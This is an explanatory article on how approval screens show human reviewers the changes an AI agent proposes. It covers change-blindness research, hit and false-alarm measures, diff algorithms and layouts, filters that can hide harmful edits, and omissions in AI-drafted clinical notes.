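# Showing human reviewers what an AI changed: highlighted differences, grouped approvals and review queues

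## The reviewer's task and how its quality is measured

AI systems now prepare changes to documents, code, records and running systems, and many of them wait for a person to approve a change before applying it. Like a copy editor or a factory inspector, the reviewer sees mostly acceptable work and has to stop the few items that are not. The quality of the review depends on both the reviewer and the interface they use.

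For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, might change three clauses in a forty-page supply contract on the buyer's behalf. It cuts the notice the supplier must give before ending the contract from ninety days to thirty, which probably hurts the buyer. In the clause on customer data, it makes deletion optional by replacing "shall delete" with "may delete". It also makes a harmless correction to a cross-reference that pointed to the wrong schedule. The buyer's lawyer must approve the new text before it goes out.

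The designer of the approval screen chooses whether the lawyer sees the whole contract, only the altered clauses, or a one-line summary of each. The contract is the *artefact*, each edit awaiting a decision is a *proposed change*, and a computed list of the differences between the old and new versions is a *diff*. The designer also chooses what to mark. A coloured background behind "may" is a *cue*, a mark that directs attention to one place. It works by raising the word's *salience*, which is how strongly the word draws the eye compared with the text around it. The same colour behind the cross-reference draws some of the lawyer's attention to an edit that hardly needs it.

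A lawyer can decide on the three edits separately or settle them with one click as a *bundle*. Bundling saves time, but if she wants the cross-reference and not the notice period, she must accept both or reject both. The agent can interrupt her at every edit or leave the edits in an *approval queue*, the list of proposed changes awaiting a decision. She works through the queue in a *session*, a single sitting whose length matters because detection can fall as it goes on. Low-risk edits might reach her only in a *digest*, a periodic summary. Sorting edits this way requires a *risk score* for each change, an estimate of how likely it is to be bad or how much harm it would do. The sorting determines the *review rate*, the share of all changes sent to a person.

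Programmers have worked with review queues for years. Each item in the queue is a *pull request*, a package of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. The code-hosting platform GitHub popularised pull requests after launching in 2008, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026).

### Why two whole versions are not enough

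The simplest screen would show the lawyer both versions of the contract in full and leave her to find the differences. This hides nothing from her, but people are bad at noticing a change by comparing what they see now with what they saw a moment ago.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, used photographs to measure this failure, which psychologists call *change blindness*. Their "flicker" method showed an original picture twice, then an altered copy twice, and repeated the cycle until the viewer pressed a key or a minute had passed. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. In each of the 48 colour photographs of ordinary scenes, one object changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. Ten people took part in each experiment. They knew which kinds of change to expect and had practised on six examples. They also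 had to describe what had changed, so a lucky key press did not count.

The changes were large, but people were still slow to find them. The experimenters had asked five other people to describe each scene, and they classed an object as central if at least three mentioned it and marginal if none did. Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to a central object and 10.9 seconds for a marginal one, although the marginal changes covered more of the picture. Some took over 50 seconds. In one photograph, a railing behind a group of people moved in plain view, and viewers took about ten seconds to find the change.

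When the blanks were removed, the average fell to 0.9 seconds and the gap between central and marginal objects disappeared. Without a blank, a change produces a flicker of motion at one spot that draws the viewer's attention. A blank makes the whole picture flash at once, so nothing shows where the change is and the viewer has to check the scene item by item.

Two follow-up experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. Showing each version for 560 milliseconds without a break made no significant difference, so the pictures had not gone by too fast to register. Naming the altered object beforehand helped people find the change much faster, so the flicker had not made things hard to see. When this cue was always right, marginal changes were no longer significantly slower to find than central ones. A cue naming the wrong object did not help. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive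 a change in an object only while they are attending to that object.

None of this research involved documents, AI or approval, so applying it to reviewers needs some care, but noticing a change very likely depends on attention there too. A lawyer comparing two printouts is always in something like the blank condition, because her eyes leave one page before they reach the other and no motion marks the difference. Her attention will presumably go to what interests her, perhaps the price, and a change to the data clause on page 31 would then be hard to notice, as the change to the railing was. Flipping between the two versions on one screen would restore the motion signal only while every line keeps its length, because adding one word near the top of a page may move everything below it.

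Experiments with text have had more mixed results. In *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, readers saw a text twice, and one word might have changed the second time. They caught more changes when text was printed in italics, much as they would with a cue. *Change detection* used pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" could turn into "plant", "rose" or "prince". People reading both sentences in their own language caught nearly every change. Bilingual readers, who saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, did better when the sentence put the changed word in focus or when the new word was unrelated to the old. Readers can evidently notice changed words, but the load on memory seems to matter, and a pair of sentences is much easier to remember than forty pages.

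The timings do not apply to text, and neither does the link between a change's size and its visibility. A bigger change in a photograph usually covers more of the image, whereas "shall" and "may" take up about the same space but have different legal effects. Text also has a fixed order, so a patient lawyer can compare the versions word by word and eventually find all three edits, but she will spend nearly all her time on identical sentences. Software can make that comparison exactly, which is the basic reason for showing a diff.

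The flicker experiments tested only whether people noticed changes, which were obvious once seen. The lawyer has the harder task of judging what a change means, and she can notice "may delete" and still wrongly approve it.

### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

A measure of review has to cover that judgement. The usual tool is *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to analyse how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for studying people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model test tasks in which a candidate checks AI-assisted work.

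A *hit* is a bad change that the reviewer stops, a *miss* is a bad change that the reviewer lets through, and a *false alarm* is a good change that the reviewer stops. The *hit rate* is the share of bad changes that the reviewer stops, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of good changes that the reviewer stops.

Suppose 1,000 changes pass through a queue and 20 of them are bad. The reviewer stops 30 changes, of which 14 are bad. The hit rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the six bad changes the reviewer missed take effect. The other 16 stops are false alarms, about 1.6% of the 980 good changes. More than half of the stops are mistakes despite this low false-alarm rate, because good changes outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1.

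Both rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell good changes from bad and, separately, on how willing the reviewer is to stop a change. In the theory, every change raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad changes tend to raise more, but some good changes raise more than some bad ones. The *decision threshold* is the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before stopping a change. Lowering it stops more bad changes and more good ones, without making the reviewer any better at telling them apart.

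If suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve of equal spread in each group, two short formulas separate the two things:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 1.6% becomes about −2.14. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime"), or *sensitivity*, is the distance between the two groups as the reviewer perceives them. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to stop anything. The reviewer in the example has a *d′* of about 2.7 and a *c* of about 0.8, which means they are fairly skilled and inclined to approve.

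Some invented colleagues, working on the same 1,000 changes, show why the separation matters.

| Reviewer | Bad changes stopped (of 20) | Good changes stopped (of 980) | *d′* | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 14 | 16 | 2.7 | 97.0% |
| About the same skill, lower threshold | 18 | 90 | 2.6 | 89.2% |
| More skill | 18 | 16 | 3.4 | 96.6% |
| Stops 30 changes at random (average) | 0.6 | 29.4 | 0 | 97.0% |

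Hits alone do not distinguish the suspicious reviewer from the skilled one, but the suspicious reviewer's four extra catches came with 74 extra false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true for a clause on customer data but is surely not true for a misplaced comma. The correct threshold depends on the harm from each kind of error and on how common bad changes are.

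AI reviewers, too, can catch more errors by rejecting more answers, without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested a setup in which one language model answered questions and another, or the same one again, reviewed the answers and could send them back for revision. The model reviewing its own work detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and brought no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. The study did not test human reviewers, but their hits and false alarms are calculated the same way.

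One way to measure human reviewers' skill separately from their threshold is to ask how confident they are, which gives much more information than the yes or no that a two-button approval screen collects. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of people checking face-recognition matches, reviewers rated pairs of faces from −3 (certain they were different people) to 3 (certain they were the same person). From these ratings, the researchers calculated *d′* and *c* at six thresholds, along with a measure of skill that does not depend on any one threshold.

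All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as bad. That is easy for a cross-reference, but the shorter notice period is bad only for the buyer. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone measuring how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness.

### Why the approval rate says little

Organisations can read an approval rate straight off the queue's log, but it is a poor substitute for the hit rate. If 1% of changes are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all changes, and over 200 changes differs from a careless one who approves everything by only two decisions on average. In the table, the reviewer who stops changes at random has the same approval rate as the one who catches 14 of the 20 bad ones. The hit rate is harder to measure because it requires knowing which approved changes were bad, and misses may stay hidden for months. Planting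 known bad items, or *seeded errors*, is one way round this.

Trends are also hard to interpret, and neither set of figures here includes a hit rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that repeat reviewers' approval rate for agent-written code rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as they gained experience, which could mean laxer review or better code. By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. They also found that a result could reverse direction depending on which defensible definition they used, such as whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

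The problem has become pressing because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, roughly six times the March number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one approval request after another, nearly all harmless, stop paying close attention to what they approve.

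Throughput figures can look normal even when reviewers are overloaded. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes institutions where reviewers have more to supervise than they can handle but keep approving work and reporting throughput as before, with little substantive review. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports something similar at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project he helps maintain. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and he saw maintainers increasingly approve changes, apparently on the basis of a coding agent's approval alone.

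## Computing and displaying a difference

A diff program finds the text that two versions share, then marks the rest of the old version as deleted and the rest of the new version as inserted. Suppose an AI agent changes "shall pay within 30 days" to "may pay within 60 days" in a supply contract. The first change makes payment optional and the second doubles the time allowed, so the reviewer needs to see both.

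### Finding what two versions share

A *subsequence* is what remains of a sequence after dropping some items and keeping the rest in order. The *longest common subsequence* of two versions is the longest one that both contain. *Spotting the Difference* (Lanna, 2009) explains that comparison tools usually compute it to get the smallest set of differences. If the items are words, the longest common subsequence of the two payment lines is "pay within days".

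A program can find the longest common subsequence of two lines by filling in a table with a row for each word in the old line and a column for each word in the new one. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the words up to that row and column. If the cell's two words match, its value is one more than that of the cell diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values in the cell above and the cell to the left. Cells outside the table count as zero.

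| | may | pay | within | 60 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shall** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **pay** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **within** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **30** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **days** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell contains the answer, which is three words, and tracing the matches back from there recovers "days", "within" and "pay". The program then deletes the two remaining old words, "shall" and "30", and inserts the two remaining new ones, "may" and "60". If the two versions have *N* and *M* items and share *L* of them, the list always has *N* + *M* − 2*L* edits, which here is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4.

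Most code tools use whole lines as the items. The two payment lines are not identical, so by that measure they share nothing, and the diff has one deletion and one insertion:

```
- shall pay within 30 days
+ may pay within 60 days
```

The reviewer now knows where to look but still has to compare ten words to find the two replacements. That is easy here. In a contract, though, a "line" of the file is often a whole paragraph, and a single altered word in a hundred-word paragraph leaves two hundred words to compare. Someone who spots the new number might also stop there and miss "may". Comparing by word removes the search:

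~~shall~~ **may** pay within ~~30~~ **60** days

Comparing single characters would make things worse. "Shall" and "may" share an "a", and "30" and "60" share a zero, so the marks would break up words and numbers. Lanna ran into a similar problem with a comparison tool for Java. The tool treated a minus sign and the number after it as separate items, so when −1 became −2, a pop-up showing the old value contained only "1", and some users reported that 1 had become −2.

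To compare code, Lanna's tool first matches whole lines, then matches *tokens* (the words, numbers and symbols that make up code) within each run of lines that differ. An earlier version that compared only tokens had severe trouble with complicated changes.

### Why several diffs can be correct

Comparing every line of one 10,000-line file with every line of another would need a table of 100 million cells. Eugene Myers published a method in 1986 that skips most of them. It treats the comparison as a grid, with the old version along the top and the new version down the side. A step to the right deletes an item, a step down inserts one, and a diagonal step, allowed only where two items match, keeps the item unchanged. Every route from the top left corner to the bottom right is a valid diff, and the shortest diff is the route with the fewest deletions and insertions.

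The algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, keeping only the furthest point on each diagonal. In the payment example, after two edits (delete "shall", insert "may") it can match "pay within" without another edit, and two more edits take it past the numbers to the end. Its running time depends mainly on the number of differences, so it is fast when the versions are nearly the same. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of code, runs this algorithm by default. In *BDiff*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed it on 2,244 real code changes, and it took about 0.05 seconds per comparison.

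A change may have more than one shortest diff. To turn "ab" into "acab", a program can insert "ac" at the front or "ca" after the first letter. Both diffs insert two letters and rebuild the new version exactly, but they can give a reader different ideas of what changed. In one of Lanna's test files, a programmer had added two functions above an existing one, and all three had the same label, `@Override`, on the line above. The diff treated the first new function's label as the old one and coloured the existing function's label as new. Many participants said that the existing function had gained a label, although it had always had it. The same thing could happen in a contract where several clauses open with "The Supplier shall".

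Besides Myers's algorithm, Git offers Minimal, Patience and Histogram. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) compared Myers with Histogram and found that Histogram described code changes better, according to a summary by Lu and colleagues.

All of these diffs are exact, meaning that applying one to the old version produces the new version, and software can check this. A language model's account of its own changes is not guaranteed to be exact. Lu and colleagues asked two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, to produce diffs, and people rating the results reported missing edits and wrong line numbers. The models also took 38 and 67 seconds on average. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to use one when an exact method finishes the job in a twentieth of a second.

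### Comparing structure instead of lines

Line breaks often have little to do with how a program is organised. *srcDiff* (Decker, Al-Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who put an existing instruction inside a new condition, so that it would run only if some options existed, and changed the name `m_widget` in it to `m_options`. A line diff shows one deleted line and three inserted ones, and the reader has to work out that the middle inserted line is the old instruction, indented and with one name changed. The srcDiff tool marks only the new condition and the replaced name.

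It can do this because it compares *syntax trees*, which represent a program as parts inside parts: a function contains a loop, and the loop contains an instruction. GumTree, released in 2014, is the best-known tool of this kind and supports around 15 programming languages, according to Falleri and Martinez. It starts at the top of both trees and pairs identical branches. It then works upwards from the bottom to pair the parts that contain them, and uses all these pairs to list additions, deletions, updates and moves. Difftastic instead searches for a path through pairs of positions in the two trees, and the shortest path to the end is the diff. Decker and colleagues report that Difftastic scales poorly on files with many changes.

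Pairing the parts requires guessing which old part became which new one. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) cites an earlier comparison that found inaccurate pairings by GumTree in 20% to 29% of file revisions. The paper gives an example from a real project, in which a programmer had replaced two copies of the same code with a single shared function. GumTree allows each part only one match, so it paired one copy with the shared function and the other with unrelated new code, which obscured the purpose of the change. The paper's own tool allows a part to have several matches and tracks code that moves between files.

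People disagree about whether tree diffs are easier to read. Decker and colleagues had 69 people judge four tools on fourteen changes to Java programs, and srcDiff was rated the most understandable and the most preferred. It deliberately uses a longer list of edits than necessary when that fits better with how programmers work. But when Lu and colleagues asked ten raters to score six tools from 1 to 6, Git's plain line diff averaged 4.61 and GumTree 4.09. Three of the five raters from industry found GumTree's output hard to understand. Lu and colleagues' own tool, BDiff, scored highest at 5.73. Both studies were run by the developers of the winning tool, and participants gave opinions about diffs rather than looking for faults.

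There is much less evidence on how well people perform with these tools. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis say that experiments with professional developers have shown the benefits of tree diffs, and cite *Spike* (Escobar, Sandoval Alcocer and colleagues, 2022). In that study, five engineers each described two large code changes, one with a syntax-aware editor and one with GitHub's ordinary diff plus a plug-in that pointed out restructured code. They did equally well with both, but the plug-in made the comparison a weak test. None of these studies shows that reviewers stop more bad changes when they see a tree diff, although it would probably save them some effort on changes like the wrapped instruction.

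### Moved and restructured material

A basic diff represents every change as deletions and insertions. If the agent moves a clause from page 4 to page 31, the lawyer sees a deletion in one place and an insertion in the other, and has to compare them to find out whether the wording also changed. Lu and colleagues describe a code change in which the programmer moved a three-line block into one condition and copied it into another. Git displayed this as four deleted lines followed by thirteen added ones.

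Their tool detects such moves by starting with an ordinary diff. It compares the deleted lines with the added lines to find possible moves, and compares every old line with the added lines to find possible copies. It then chooses the combination of matches that gives a short, plausible list of edits. By default it ignores single-line moves, because short lines often match by accident. On 3,000 files with artificial changes, it correctly identified about 83% of moved or copied blocks, compared with 95% of edits of all kinds. In complicated cases, some raters found its many move and copy marks more confusing than Git's plain output.

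A wrong move label may do more harm than a missing one, since a reviewer who reads "moved, unchanged" will probably skip the text. The view therefore has to mark any edits inside the moved block. It should also show where the block went, because its new position can change its meaning. For example, a limit on liability that moves from the general terms into the schedule on software support might now apply only to claims about support, even with the same wording.

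Programmers move a lot of code when *refactoring*, or reorganising a program without intending to change what it does. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021), a study at Xerox, found that reviews of refactoring had both significantly longer durations and significantly more discussion than other reviews. Some diff tools now detect common refactorings and label them. One such tool, *RAID* (2021), reduced the median number of lines to review from 14.5 to 2 for moved code and from 113 to 55 for code split off into its own function. Eight professional developers used it for three months, but there was no controlled experiment. Showing fewer lines helps only if the omitted lines did not change.

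Other tools draw a map of the program instead of showing its text. *Rasoi* (2026) does this for changes made by coding agents, so its findings come from people checking AI output. One participant had asked an agent to split a program into separate modules, then noticed that the map contained no new parts. The participant became suspicious, and running the program confirmed that the agent had broken it. The missing modules would have been harder to notice among the many changes in a line diff. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges changes by which function calls which. Seven developers compared it with GitHub's view, but the researchers told them to focus on understanding the code rather than finding as many issues as possible, so the study provides little evidence about how well the tool helps reviewers find issues.

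### What a view may safely hide

Many differences are noise. When a programmer reformats a file, hundreds of lines may change only in their spacing, and most diff tools can leave such changes out. In some languages this is dangerous. Python uses indentation to decide which instructions belong to a loop, as in this function that adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
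        result = result + p
    return result
```

Given the prices 5, 7 and 9, it returns 21. Now suppose an agent indents the last line by four more spaces. The `return` becomes part of the loop, the function stops after the first price, and the answer is 5. An ordinary line diff shows the change, though it is easy to overlook, because the deleted and inserted lines contain the same two words:

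```
-    return result
+        return result
```

A view that ignores whitespace does not show this edit. Neither does a word-by-word view that uses spaces only to separate words, even when it isn't set to ignore whitespace. Syntax tools vary in how they handle indentation. Lu and colleagues found that GumTree does not report changes to a block's indentation. A tool that parses Python correctly should still catch this edit, because the `return` now sits under the loop in the syntax tree, but a designer would do well to test the tool on this example.

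A filter removes something, such as spaces, from both versions and shows no difference if what remains is the same. This saves the reviewer time when the hidden change is harmless, but if the change is bad, even the most careful reviewer will miss it. If a filter hid two out of 20 bad changes, no reviewer could catch more than 90% of them. A view should therefore hide only differences known to have no effect.

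Whether a difference has an effect depends on the kind of text that changed. In Java, spaces between symbols do not affect the running program, so Lanna could reasonably ignore them, but a space inside a quoted message changes what the user reads. Decker and colleagues point out that other syntax tools discard comments and preprocessor directives as well as whitespace. Preprocessor directives alter a program before the computer translates it, and they can switch whole sections on or off. Comments do not affect the running program, but they may mislead the next programmer, and a coding agent that reads the file later may act on them.

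Software can sometimes prove that a change is harmless. If a Python file has the same syntax tree before and after reformatting, the new spacing has not changed the instructions. Contracts have no such test, even though indentation can affect their meaning too. For example, the words "unless the Buyer agrees in writing" may qualify every item in a list if they are at the left margin below it, but only the last item if they are indented under that item.

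The rule does add clutter. An early version of Lanna's tool highlighted every difference in spacing, and the result was nearly meaningless. If nobody can show that a difference is harmless, the view can shrink it to a short note, such as "indentation changed on 1 line", which the reviewer can open.

### Unified, side-by-side and inline layouts

The same list of differences can appear in several layouts. A *unified* view has one column, with deleted lines above the lines that replace them, as in the first display of the payment clause. An *inline* view, like tracked changes in a word processor, runs old and new words together in a single text and strikes out the deletions. A *side-by-side* (or *split*) view puts the versions in parallel columns:

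| Old | New |
|---|---|
| **shall** pay within **30** days | **may** pay within **60** days |

Lanna ran the most informative experiment on layout. Sixteen people with some knowledge of Java each compared six pairs of files, three in the side-by-side view of the programming tool Eclipse and three in Lanna's single-column view. Lanna's view merged both versions into one text, coloured additions, deletions and modifications differently, and showed the original of a modified word on request. After each pair, participants described every change they had found.

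Participants were about 60% faster on average with the merged view than with the side-by-side view, leaving out one very slow participant. With the merged view, 14% of their answers were wrong or incomplete, compared with 20% for side-by-side. The evidence on speed is strong, but the evidence on errors is weaker because the difference was statistically significant for only one of the six pairs of files and only narrowly significant for all six combined.

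Some of the errors had obvious causes. One change lay beyond the right edge of the narrow side-by-side column, and only two of eight people scrolled across and found it, but all eight found it in the merged view. Reordered lines caused the most trouble in both layouts. The side-by-side view was better for these, because people who could not make sense of the marks could read the two versions separately. Reconstructing either version from the merged view was much harder.

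The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the single column, because Lanna's tool also marked smaller units and sorted the changes by type. Either feature might have helped in a side-by-side view. Lanna ran the sessions and graded the answers, and participants knew which tool was new. The participants described changes made by human programmers, which is a different task from deciding whether an AI's change is safe.

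In a later study, *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views*, Sandoval Alcocer, Cossio-Chavalier and colleagues (2023) did ask people to look for bugs. They tracked the eye movements of 12 participants using GitHub's split and unified views. Participants seemed to experience less visual strain with the unified view, but no difference between the layouts was statistically significant. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

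Deletions need care in any view built around the new version. The editor that Escobar and colleagues tested showed only the new code, with a small icon where code had been deleted, and two of the five engineers thought the icon marked the code beside it as deleted. Showing the old words in place, struck through, avoids this confusion but makes the text longer. The colours and marks also affect where reviewers look, which can help or hinder them.

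TreeWriter, a program in which authors arrange a long document as a tree of sections and ask an AI assistant to revise them, combines two layouts. Its confirmation screen shows the original text on the left and a version with the proposed changes highlighted on the right (Zhang, Du and colleagues, *TreeWriter*, 2026). Authors can edit the proposal before accepting it, and the highlighting then updates to show the final difference from the original. The program also keeps every accepted version, so a mistaken approval is easy to undo.

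Twelve students edited long articles in both TreeWriter and Google Docs with its Gemini assistant. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One student asked to use an external diff tool while working in Google Docs. The programs differed in many other ways, so TreeWriter's confirmation screen may not explain the higher rating. Many participants also said that they often accepted the AI's suggestions without looking closely, so showing them a clear diff was evidently not enough to make them read it.

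Together, these studies support marking changes word by word but do not show which layout is best. An inline view is probably better for a few scattered edits, like those in the payment clause, and a side-by-side view for passages the agent has rewritten or reordered. Letting the reviewer switch between the two takes little extra work.

### Tables, records, images and arguments

The usefulness of a table diff depends heavily on which items the program matches. Suppose an agent sorts a 500-row price list by product name and mistakenly changes one price from 4.10 to 41.00. A line diff would report a large share of the rows as deleted and inserted, with the wrong price among them. If the program first pairs rows by product code and then compares them column by column, it finds one changed cell and a new row order. The new order is still worth reporting, in case another program reads the list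 by position. If the rows don't have unique codes, the program has to guess which ones correspond, as it does with syntax trees.

A record, such as a patient's file, is simpler to compare because its fields have names. The view can list only the fields that changed, with the old and new values together, as in "dose: 5 mg → 50 mg". Comparing meanings as well as characters helps, since "4 March 2026" and "2026-03-04" are the same date. The rule about hiding applies here too. A program may treat an empty allergy field and one that reads "none known" as equivalent, but the empty field could mean that nobody asked.

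With images, a program can subtract one version from the other, pixel by pixel, and display what is left. The images have to line up exactly, or every edge will appear as a change. Resaving a compressed image also alters many pixels slightly, so designers usually ignore differences below some minimum. That minimum is another filter, and it could hide a faint mark on a medical scan. A good alternative is to flip between the two aligned images with no gap. This hides nothing, and the change draws attention, as it did in the experiments by Rensink and colleagues.

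Arguments are the hardest case because a complete rewording can leave the reasoning the same, and altering one assumption can change the reasoning but few of the words. *PROOFDIFF* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares mathematical proofs by their steps. It first maps each proof's claims, definitions and steps, and shows which depend on which. A language model does much of the mapping, and every item on the map points back to the passage it came from. The system then proposes matches between items in the two maps, where one item may match several, and gives each match a confidence score between 0 and 1.

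Tsafrir and colleagues tried ProofDiff on four pairs of AI-generated proofs. In one pair, a model had shortened a detailed proof of the mean value theorem from calculus. ProofDiff linked several separate steps of the long version to a single step of the short one, where a word diff would have shown mostly deletions. In another pair, two proofs reached the same inequality by different methods. At the default confidence level of 0.75, ProofDiff matched only the shared definition and the theorem statement, and correctly left the two methods unmatched.

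These four examples show that the approach can work, but not how often. The proofs were short, nobody outside the team checked the matches, and no reviewers used the system to look for errors. The confidence scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such matches are right.

A word that a text diff marks as inserted was not at that point in the old version, but a step that ProofDiff leaves unmatched may be new or may have a match that the system failed to find. Tsafrir and colleagues therefore call such a step "unresolved" until a human reviewer decides that it is "unique". A match can also be wrong, which could make an altered step look familiar. Anyone who uses a view like this to approve changes should also have an exact text diff available, since the map may leave out the one assumption that the AI changed.

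## What a list of changes cannot show

A reviewer can read all of an exact diff and still approve a bad change, because the diff leaves out unchanged text that an edit has made wrong and anything the agent should have added but didn't. A diff is also almost no help in reviewing a document that has no earlier version, or a command whose effect depends on the system that runs it.

### Unchanged text that is now wrong

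Suppose a shop's program works out shipping costs from a parcel's weight in kilograms, and an agent switches the function to grams:

```
- def shipping_cost(weight_kg):
-     return 4 + 2 * weight_kg
+ def shipping_cost(weight_g):
+     return 4 + 0.002 * weight_g
```

Every line of this diff is correct, but another file still contains a *caller*, meaning code that uses the function. It calls `shipping_cost(12)` for a twelve-kilogram parcel. The function now treats 12 as grams, so the charge falls from 28 to about 4.02. The diff doesn't show the caller because the agent didn't edit that file.

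The same thing can happen in the supply contract, where the agent cut the supplier's notice period from ninety days to thirty. Suppose another clause requires the supplier to hand over its stock records sixty days before the contract ends. A supplier that gives thirty days' notice has already missed that deadline. The lawyer sees the new notice period in the list of changes, but not the stock records clause that depended on the old one, because the agent didn't edit that clause.

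In *How I Review LLM-generated Code*, the software developer Keleher says he trusts a colleague's diff but opens whole files when the code comes from an AI, partly because the diff does not show him "the places that the LLM failed to update". Colleagues can also forget to update code that calls a changed function.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers mention code outside the diff. His program matched the names in 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests against the rest of each codebase. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many such references. On one documentation change, for example, a reviewer pointed to an existing function that was the more usual choice. The odds of such a reference rose by about 35% for each tenfold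 increase in the number of code files. Farrag found a similar pattern in human-written pull requests, which suggests that the gap comes from reviewing by diff and has little to do with AI.

These comments don't show how often a change breaks something elsewhere. Many probably only suggest a function to reuse, and reviewers leave no comment about a broken caller they never thought of.

Software can find many of the affected places. Most code editors can list a function's callers, and a contract tool could list every clause that refers to an altered clause or uses an altered definition. An approval screen could show these passages below the diff, marked as unchanged. The list would still miss some affected passages. The clause on stock records, for example, mentions the end of the contract but not the notice period, so a search for cross-references would not find it.

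### Omissions

A diff shows a sentence that an agent deleted, because the old version contains it, but not one that the agent failed to add, because neither version does. Suppose a buyer asked for four changes to a contract, including a cap on price rises, and the agent left out the cap. The diff shows three plausible edits, and the buyer's lawyer will catch the mistake only if she compares them with the buyer's instructions.

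Most of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI *scribes* record a consultation and draft the note for a clinician to approve. If a patient mentions that she stopped taking her blood thinner last week and the draft leaves this out, the note will still read well.

AI-written clinical documents seem to err most often by omission. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight recorded consultations and found that omissions were the most common error. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patient charts, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five *hallucinations*, or statements that the record does not support.

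Hallucinations are more likely than omissions to be dangerous. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), gives an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences and a hallucination rate of 1.47% of note sentences. About 44% of the hallucinations could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are also harder for a reviewer to spot. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) likewise argues that a clinician can see a false statement and remove it, but has to notice that something is missing and reconstruct the visit from memory to catch an omission.

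AI checkers are worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) started with accurate notes and made flawed copies with one error each. A language model then read the transcript and scored each note. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, tried eight ways of setting up this judge. The judge gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

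Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing definite to check. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two methods built this way flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes.

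People can use such a list too. The lawyer's list would show the matching edit beside each of the buyer's instructions, with a blank beside the forgotten price cap. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences in a patient's record that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the tool. With it, they found 60.3% themselves, or 79.0% if the tool's flags count as detections, and reviews took no longer. The lower figure matters more for an approval queue, because a flag has no effect unless the reviewer acts on it.

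This approach saves reviewers little reading on long records. At its standard setting, CARE is designed to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average. To do that on hospital discharge records, it highlighted about 236 of the 359 sentences in a typical record.

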